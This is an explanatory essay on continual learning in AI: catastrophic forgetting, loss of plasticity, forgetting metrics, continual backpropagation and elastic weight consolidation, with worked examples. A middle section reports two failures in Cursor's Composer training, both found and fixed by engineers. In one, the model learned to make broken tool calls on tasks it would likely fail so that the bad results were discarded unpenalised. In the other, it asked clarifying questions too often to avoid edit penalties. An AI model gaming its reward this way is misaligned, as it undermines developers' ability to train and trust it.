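# Self-Aware and Durable Learning Systems: How AI Can Manage Its Own Learning Without Forgetting

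## Learning after release: the basic ideas

A machine learning system is durable if it keeps what it has learned, continues to learn, and detects when its knowledge no longer fits the world. It is self-aware, in a narrow technical sense, if it estimates what it does and does not know and uses that estimate to guide further learning. The large language models that most people use do not learn from being used. Companies train them, stop the training, and release them, and the models slowly go out of date until newer ones replace them. Researchers in continual learning look for ways to let a system learn from a sequence of data or tasks without retraining it from scratch. This is difficult because teaching a system something new can damage what it could do before. In an AI model, it may also weaken the safety training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly.

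### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they determine its behaviour.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. When a language model learns to predict the next word, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

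For each weight, the training program then works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. One gradient step moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a single weight, which is currently 2. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network outputs 6, and the loss, measured as the squared error, is 9. The slope is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step raises the weight by 0.18 to 2.18. The output rises to 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05. Training a large model repeats this process an enormous number of times on successive batches of examples.

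Nothing in the formula refers to earlier examples. If the toy network had already learned that an input of 1 should give 2, the step would change its output for that input from exactly 2 to 2.18.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on new data. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for instance, built its 2026 model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reinforcement learning gives the model a score, called the reward, for what it did, instead of showing it the right answer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

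### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

A language model usually goes through four stages, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) lists as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The test results apply to the model people use because its weights stay the same after the freeze.

The drawback is that the model cannot improve in use. The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If its training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a team's code no matter how often the team corrects it. Eventually the developers gather feedback, train and test a second version, and use it to replace the first.

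Suppose instead that CodeBot's weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. It can now learn the team's conventions. But after six months its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, so their findings are becoming out of date. Mistakes also become harder to undo. A developer can delete a bad document from an external memory store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a bad lesson from the weights.

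An update is any lasting change to a system after release, and it can alter the weights, the standing instructions or the stored memory. Some commercial products already accumulate memory. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026).

As of December 2026, developers still update leading models by replacing the old weights with a new version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never alters the weights behind an existing model ID, and a new version always gets a new ID. A model's knowledge so ages while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, 9 June 2026 as its release date and June 2027 as its earliest retirement date. Its knowledge was at least four months old at release and will be more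 than sixteen months old at retirement. Its successor came out on 1 September under its own ID, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also has a fixed knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum.

Developers can replace models quickly. In October 2026, Palazzolo counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month (*Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*). A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that it can change the systems around a model, such as the safety classifiers that screen its traffic, and that this occasionally causes small differences in what users see.

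Agents that learn continuously from their own experience remain a research goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build them. In an October 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating.

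At least one commercial product has come closer to continual learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and ships an improved version as often as every five hours. Strictly speaking, this is the old cycle run very fast, since each version has fixed weights while it serves users and has to pass tests before it replaces the last one. But the difference from continual learning is slight for someone who uses the product over a month.

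### Where "self-aware" and "durable" come from

The terms "self-aware" and "durable" come from *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). The roadmap lists "self-aware learning" as one of three research priorities, alongside integrated intelligence and meaningful interaction between people and machines. Durable systems are one of four areas in its chapter titled "Self-aware learning". The roadmap was published by the Computing Community Consortium, which is part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It grew out of community workshops, whose chairs included Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University.

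This self-knowledge falls under trustworthy learning. According to the CRA roadmap, each AI system should have a competence model, which describes the conditions under which its outputs are reliable. The model should account for gaps in the training data, differences between the conditions of training and use, and faults in how the system represents or acquires knowledge. By 2040, every AI system should be able to build such a model of itself and keep it up to date.

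A competence model can also guide learning by separating two sources of uncertainty. A diagnostic system's prediction for a patient may be uncertain because its data include few similar cases, and more data would help. The prediction may also be uncertain because the course of the illness is unpredictable, in which case more data of the same kind will not help much.

"Self-aware" here means only that the system has usable information about its own limits. This doesn't require consciousness. Even a table, which has no inner life, would be a crude competence model if it listed a diagnostic system's error rates by age group.

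The term "durable" implies a criticism of machine learning systems in 2019, which were short-lived. Their owners often retrained them from scratch, in many cases every day. The CRA roadmap gives the example of a medical system that learns to diagnose flu one winter. When flu returns the next winter, the system should recall what it learned and work out how it applies to the new season. Existing systems at the time had no long-term memory of this kind.

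Durability, on this account, takes four abilities:

- **Handling data shift**, meaning a change in the world or the inputs that makes past training data unrepresentative. The change can be as dull as a new sensor that rescales its own readings. A system with a record of the replacement could convert the new readings to the old scale and leave the model alone.
- **Memory.** A traffic model that trains on data from a road closure can lose what it knew about the open road, and has to learn it again when the road reopens.
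- **Transfer** of knowledge to a related problem, as when developers adapt a recogniser of dogs to cats.
- **Learning from very little data.** A system that has studied the beaks and plumage of many birds might recognise a wood thrush from its first example, by comparing it with a robin.

The milestones run to 2039. After 5 years, systems should identify and correct data shift in a focused domain, such as one kind of medical diagnosis, and there should be better methods for transfer and for learning from few examples or none. After 10 years, systems should begin to combine two or more of the four abilities, though this goal is vague enough that people could long disagree about whether anyone has reached it. After 20 years, "truly durable" systems should have all four at once and handle completely new tasks competently.

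It is more useful, I would suggest, to sort the matter by what can go wrong.

A durable learning system must retain old knowledge, adapt to new data, and notice when the two no longer agree. A system can do one of these and fail at the others. A frozen model keeps what it learned but cannot adapt. A flu model fine-tuned every week on the latest cases adapts well, but by summer it may have forgotten what it learned in winter. Either model can run for months without any sign that a mutated virus has made its diagnoses unreliable. Noticing the mismatch also matters because further learning is sometimes the wrong response. When a model no longer applies at all, the CRA roadmap proposes that the system flag itself for re-engineering and careful re-testing.

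*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the German engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production, and storing all the old sensor data for retraining was often infeasible. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence on retaining and adapting in a narrow system, but weaker evidence on noticing, because the manufacturer knows when it introduces a new product. The result therefore only partly matches the roadmap's 5-year milestone.

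### Four decisions in every update

Any update involves four choices: which data to learn from, how to change the system, whether to keep the result, and whether to release it. Keeping and releasing are separate because a developer may keep a new version for further work without giving it to users. Either people or the system can make each choice, as the case of a coding assistant shows.

| Update decision | People decide | The system decides |
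|---|---|---|
| Which data to learn from | Engineers select examples of good code | The assistant picks out tasks it failed and writes exercises on them |
| How to change the system | Engineers choose the training method and the reward | The assistant writes its own training script or edits its own instructions |
| Whether to keep the result | Engineers compare the old and new versions | The assistant tests the new version and judges whether it is better |
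| Whether to release it | A manager approves the new version | The assistant switches users over when it judges the version ready |

Many real systems fall between the two columns, with people writing a rule and software carrying it out. Composer, for example, learns from users' interactions with its current version. In each cycle, Cursor's software converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards, and the training program calculates new values for all the weights. The new version is then tested to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. These tests serve as an update gate, a check that a proposed update must pass before it takes effect. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version. The cycle is also kept short so that training stays nearly on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own outputs rather than those of an older version.

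In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found modest gains. The assistant's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

They also describe two failures in which the model came to influence decisions that were formally Cursor's. In the first, Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor initially discarded any training example with an invalid call. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers had written the rule for selecting data, but the model's outputs now determined which failures the rule removed. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

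The other failure was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

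## Forgetting old things and losing the ability to learn new ones

Developers need update gates such as Cursor's because further training can harm a network in two ways. The network may lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large, or it may get worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. Either problem can occur without the other, and fixing one may not help with the other.

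### Forgetting with two weights

Forgetting can happen in a model small enough to work through by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, which both start at 0:

y = w1x1 + w2x2

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 1. At first the model outputs 0. The two inputs are equal, so both weights have the same slope, and gradient steps raise them together until they reach (0.5, 0.5) and the output is 1.

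Task B has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 0, but the model outputs 0.5. Because x2 is 0, changing w2 doesn't affect the output, so the slope for w2 is zero and w2 stays at 0.5. Training changes only w1, which drops to 0. With the final weights (0, 0.5), the model gets task B exactly right, but on task A it now outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

The model forgot task A even though two weights are enough to solve both tasks. The weights (0, 1) give 1 on task A and 0 on task B, as required. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 solves task A, and any pair with w1 = 0 solves task B, so (0, 1) is the only pair that solves both. Training on task B stopped at (0, 0.5) because the loss on task B is already zero there. Only task A's data could have pushed w2 up, and they were no longer part of the training.

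### Measuring what a model forgets

To measure forgetting, researchers test a model on every task after every stage of training. They write R(i,j) for the accuracy on task j after the model has trained on tasks 1 to i in order. The standard measures based on this table of scores go back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

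| Trained so far | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task 1 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The average of the last row, 76.7%, is the final accuracy. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it. With T tasks in all, the formula is:

backward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (R(T,j) − R(j,j)), summed over j = 1 to T − 1

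In the example, this is ((60 − 80) + (80 − 90)) / 2 = −15 points. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive one means later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks give the model a head start on later ones. It compares the score on each task just before the model trains on it with a baseline b(j), usually the score of an untrained model:

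forward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (R(j−1,j) − b(j)), summed over j = 2 to T

In the example it is ((55 − 50) + (60 − 50)) / 2 = 7.5 points.

The amount of forgetting reported depends on how it is measured. One measure in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the best score a model ever had on a task. In the example, task 1 peaked at 90% after the model had trained on task 2, so average forgetting comes to 20 points instead of 15. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that a good average score can hide a collapse on one task.

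A model can also score a perfect zero on backward transfer by never learning anything. The diagonal of the table helps detect this because it shows the score on each task right after training on it. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average of these scores as "learning accuracy". In the example, it is 86.7%.

A model can learn a series of tasks without severe forgetting. In one run by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato on twenty tasks, the model scored 17.8% on the nineteenth task before training on it, 82.0% just after, and 80.8% after the twentieth task. Over the whole run, backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones) was slightly positive, at 0.4 points.

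### The first demonstrations

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, describes their experiment. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). Once it knew these perfectly, they taught it the 17 sums that include a two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, and to 1% after ten. After fifteen, the network could not answer any of the old sums correctly. Accuracy fell at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

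McCloskey and Cohen compared how networks and people forget. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot abruptly.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting when networks studied items one after another. The networks also had trouble telling studied items from new ones, and more learning often made this worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that had some memories before the test began, but none solved both problems.

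These results drew researchers' attention to an older question, the stability–plasticity dilemma: how can a system learn from new input without disrupting what it has already learned? A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding a row doesn't change the others, but it has no answer for an input that isn't in the table. A neural network uses the same set of weights for every input, which lets it generalise to inputs it wasn't trained on but also means that a change made for one input can spoil the answer to another. French regarded this sharing of weights as the root cause of catastrophic forgetting.

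The amount of damage depends on how the new material relates to the old. By the time of French's review, researchers had found that interference could disappear in highly regular domains if a network had first trained on a random sample of the same kind of material, because new examples then resembled old ones and required little change to the network. The cognitive scientist James McClelland similarly says that interference can become catastrophic when a network rapidly learns something inconsistent with what it has already learned.

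Large language models also forget, even though they begin with an enormous amount of general training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Luo and colleagues in which successive rounds of fine-tuning weakened models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more.

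### Erased or out of reach?

When a network stops giving the right answer, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge in a form that the question no longer retrieves. The early experiments could not distinguish the two because researchers counted an answer as forgotten if any part of the output was too far from its target.

One way to test whether any old learning survives is to teach the material again and time it. If relearning is much faster than learning was the first time, some of it has survived. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this measure, known as savings, on human memory in the nineteenth century. According to French, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases in which they couldn't. The two-weight model shows some savings. It output 0 on task A before any training and outputs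 0.5 after task B, so it has half as far to go when it relearns task A.

Animals can fail the same test. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They adjusted no faster to the second change than to the first, which suggests that they had forgotten the 40-second interval. Rats that learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly.

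For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues' *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026). They made up facts (for example, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C) and wrote twenty of them, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights and merged it into the model before moving on to the next. They trained some models on a single sentence per fact, repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences in a practical situation.

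The researchers then asked questions that had not appeared in training. One was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to conclude correctly that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only repeated the fact. After learning a single fact, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict. They could recite the fact but often couldn't use it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

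After all twenty facts, the models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly under strict grading. Those trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. (Several versions of distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's outputs, came out in between.)

It would be natural to conclude that varied examples fix each fact more firmly in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by writing one fact, followed by ten others, and varying the two kinds of training independently. These were the scores on the original fact at the end:

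| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training the model on varied examples of later facts raised its retention of the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. For developers, this means that training carefully on a fact does little to protect it if later training is careless.

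The reason varied examples do less damage is less clear. Training repeatedly on one sentence moved the weights further in total than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger movements generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not hold the size of the change constant, so variety itself may explain only part of the difference. They also tried a penalty that discourages successive updates from acting on the same directions in the network's internal signals. The penalty reduced this overlap but had little effect on accuracy, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it on the harder questions.

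To see whether the lost facts had left a trace, the team tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. Across three runs, there were 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements could no longer use a fact in any question. In these cases, the model kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training on the fact. If training had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, for example, keeping 69% of the gain would leave it at about −19. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact written later. The models seem to have kept something of the old facts while answering with newer ones.

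Other studies also suggest that a model can retain what it seems to have forgotten. Among the studies O'Neill and colleagues cite, Kotha and colleagues recovered lost behaviour by making prompts less like the fine-tuning data. Holmov and colleagues undid more than 70% of a set of edits to a model's factual knowledge by masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights. According to Hou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that some of the forgetting measured in language models is "spurious", meaning that the model keeps the underlying knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

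I would not conclude from this that forgetting is mostly a retrieval problem. A higher log-probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and some of the increase might come from the model assigning higher probability to strange statements in general. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered from the weights. The facts were also chosen to be difficult for the model, since most contradicted what it had already learned.

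The training also weakened the model's broader abilities. After it was taught twenty facts with varied examples, the gentler method, its average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in applying an invented fact that it had never trained on, but was given in the prompt, fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. The model could still use most facts given in the prompt, but some of its failures on the old facts may have come from a general decline in its abilities.

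### Losing the ability to learn

In the table of scores, forgetting appears as a drop down a column, where the same task is retested later. Loss of plasticity appears along the diagonal, which holds the model's score on each task right after training on it. If all tasks are equally hard and the model scores 90% on the first, 80% on the hundredth and 70% on the thousandth, it is getting worse at learning, though it might still remember perfectly whatever it learned.

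In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Rich Sutton, tested whether a network loses its ability to learn as it trains on one task after another. They used 1,000 classes of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses, or stop signs from school buses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images for each task, and the researchers then measured its accuracy on 200 new images. They never went back to earlier tasks. Since the tasks stay about equally difficult, falling accuracy means that the network is losing its ability to learn.

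On early tasks the networks reached up to 88%. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, or worse. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on all the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. At each stage the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The network trained in stages did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

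The decline could be much more dramatic in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. With a standard algorithm, it walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed every time.

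A network has hidden units between its input and output. In the most common type, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. During long training, a unit's weights can reach values that make the sum negative for every input. The unit then always outputs zero, and the slope of the error with respect to each incoming weight is also zero, so gradient steps no longer change those weights. In a test on scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to 25% of units were stuck at zero after 800 tasks at one learning rate.

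Besides dead units, Dohare and colleagues saw the average weight grow larger, which tends to slow learning, and the remaining units become more redundant, so fewer of them contributed anything distinctive. On the digit test, Adam, one of the most widely used methods for adjusting weights, made two of these three signs worse than the ordinary method did. About 60% of units died and redundancy rose sharply, while the weights grew about as large under both methods. These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, also increased it without making any of the three signs noticeably worse.

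### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose keeps ordinary training and adds a slow turnover of hidden units. Backpropagation is the usual procedure for calculating the slopes in a network, and they call their version continual backpropagation. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. It updates a score for each hidden unit, called its utility, which measures how much the unit has recently contributed to the next layer.
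3. When a replacement is due in a layer, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those above a minimum age.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its age and utility to zero.

The utility is a running average:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × (sum of the |outgoing weights|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't count. If a unit's output is 2 and its outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.25, its current contribution is 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. A dead unit's contribution is always 0, so its utility shrinks by 1% per step until the algorithm replaces it.

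The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output at first. Gradient steps can then increase these weights if the unit is useful. The minimum age gives the unit time to become useful, since it would otherwise have the lowest utility in the layer and be replaced next. Replacements are rare. On CIFAR-100, the algorithm replaced a fraction of 0.00001 of the last layer's 512 units per step, or about one unit every 200 steps.

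Continual backpropagation did best in the ImageNet test and removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Combined with L2 regularisation, a much older and simpler technique that pulls all weights slightly towards zero, it also kept the ant walking. L2 regularisation did quite well on its own in the ImageNet test, where networks using it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But on the ant with constant friction, it kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

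### Do language models lose plasticity?

These experiments used image networks and simulated robots. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive at the time. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) have since tested smaller language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. They then started again with fresh English text, for up to 48 cycles in total.

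After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. Vietnamese therefore remained new to the original model throughout the experiment.

At first, more training on other languages often made a model better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model started to get worse at it. The two smallest started to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights didn't until the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model improved on its first-cycle result by a little over 1.5% before it started to decline.

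To predict when the decline begins, the researchers fitted a formula in which P is the number of weights and each task is 5 billion tokens in one language:

number of tasks before the decline = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Since the exponent is less than 1, doubling the size of a model delays the problem by a factor of about 1.77 rather than 2. A model with 1 billion weights should begin to lose plasticity after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion tokens. Both predictions agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with 1 billion weights responded less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but found no consistent effect in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens.

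This is suggestive, but the formula is based on eight models, two of which fit it poorly, and the prediction for 7 billion weights extrapolates to more than twenty times the size of the largest model tested. Springer and colleagues' models also trained on a constant mixture of data, whereas the formula comes from models trained on a sequence of languages. To see how much that difference mattered, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on all eight languages mixed together. These models lost plasticity too, so abrupt changes of task are not the whole cause, though the largest of the three took 475 billion tokens to fall below its initial level instead of 320 billion.

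Idle units do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity of the three that the researchers examined most closely, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Replacing idle units, as continual backpropagation does, may therefore not be enough for language models. The researchers did not test that method on theirs.

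There is better evidence for keeping weights small. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models gained more from fine-tuning if their initial training had used a larger weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that a model can gain more even when it finishes initial training with a higher loss. A developer who chooses the setting by that loss alone may therefore get a model that is harder to update.

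For a company that replaces its models every few months, loss of plasticity mainly affects how well a heavily trained model can be fine-tuned. It is a much more serious obstacle to building an agent that keeps learning for years, as Sutton and Javed want to do at Oak Lab.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the overview that Sequoia Capital published with its podcast. This fits a long-held view that the standard methods are the problem. In the undated slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues argue that better learning algorithms are not hard to find, and they treat storing old data for retraining as an admission that standard deep learning doesn't work.

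The experiments of Dohare and colleagues don't support the claim about forgetting, because they didn't test for forgetting. In the ImageNet test, the network could have forgotten each pair of classes as soon as the next pair arrived without lowering its score. On CIFAR-100, it kept training on everything it had to remember, and the ant's reward depended only on how well it walked on the current floor.

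There is also reason to doubt that continual backpropagation, as published, would prevent forgetting, because it still takes an ordinary gradient step every time. The two-weight model has no hidden units to replace, so the algorithm would train it exactly as before, and the model's answer to task A would still fall to 0.5.

In a larger network the algorithm might make forgetting worse, because a unit's utility reflects only its recent activity. If a unit was essential to an old task but outputs zero on the new one, its utility falls below 1% of its former value within 500 steps. It then looks like a unit that was never useful, and the algorithm may replace it. Replacements are rare, so this could take a long time, and only an experiment could show how much it matters.

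*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Sutton, describes a design in which the system learns a separate learning rate for each weight from experience. This could help in principle. If w1 had had a learning rate of zero during task A, training would have changed only w2 and ended at (0, 1), and task B would have caused no damage. But the learning rates have to be right before task B arrives, because once it has arrived, w2's slope is zero and no learning rate can change it. The system would need to have trained on similar tasks often enough to discover which weights it can safely rely on.

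Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention an algorithm by Cho and colleagues (2026) that is meant to both preserve plasticity and prevent forgetting in language models with more than a billion weights. Its plasticity tests covered only eight tasks, which may be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear.

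## Protecting old knowledge with penalties, replay and separate parameters

The two-weight model forgot task A because its training on task B included nothing about task A. Researchers protect old knowledge in three main ways. They penalise changes to the weights (also called parameters) that old tasks depend on, mix old examples into the new training data (replay), or leave the old weights alone and put the new learning in separate ones.

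### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

The method comes from Bayes' rule, which tells us how probable a hypothesis is once we have seen some data. Here each hypothesis is a setting of the weights, w. If the data for tasks A and B are independent given the weights, then:

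log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

Training on both tasks at once would maximise the left side. On the right, the first term is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, which is easy to compute. The second term holds all the information that task A's data give about the weights. It is far too complicated to compute exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

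1. Suppose training on task A ended at the weights a, at the bottom of a valley where all the slopes are zero. Close to the bottom, the valley has roughly the shape of a bowl: −log p(w | A) ≈ ½ × Σ Hij (wi − ai)(wj − aj) + constant. The sum runs over all pairs of weights, and Hij is the curvature, or how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes.
2. Curvature is expensive to compute. EWC replaces H with the number of training examples times the Fisher information F, which requires only slopes.
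3. F has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a model with a billion weights means a billion billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, where each weight pairs with itself.
4. An adjustable strength, λ, takes the place of the number of examples.

Training on task B then minimises:

loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fi (wi − ai)²

The data for task A no longer appear. EWC needs only two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance.

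### Fisher information and the two-weight model

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its weights. Each entry Fij is the average product of two slopes, those of log p(y | x) with respect to weights i and j. The average is over old inputs x and answers y drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. A diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one weight, so if it is zero, a tiny change to that weight would not affect the predictions on those inputs.

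We can apply this to the two-weight model by treating its output as the centre of a bell curve of possible answers with variance 1. The loss is then half the squared error plus a constant, and the slope of log p(y | x) for weight i is (y − output) × xi. Since (y − output)² averages 1, Fij is xi × xj. Task A's input is (1, 1), so all four entries of F equal 1.

After task A the weights are (0.5, 0.5). With a diagonal penalty of strength 1, training on task B minimises:

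½w1² + ½(w1 − 0.5)² + ½(w2 − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5). The model now outputs 0.75 on task A instead of 1, and 0.25 on task B instead of 0, so it has solved neither. A different λ would only shift the error from one task to the other, because the two errors always add up to 0.5.

With the full matrix, the penalty becomes ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², and training minimises:

½w1² + ½(w1 + w2 − 1)²

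Both terms are zero at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. The off-diagonal entries show that a rise in w2 can make up for a fall in w1. The diagonal penalty omits these entries, so it holds w2 at 0.5 when w2 needs to move.

Large networks have far more weights than they need for any one task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reason that a good solution to a new task therefore probably lies close to the solution to the old task.

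### How well the penalty works

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier scrambles. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task better, but the network could not learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many scrambles in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

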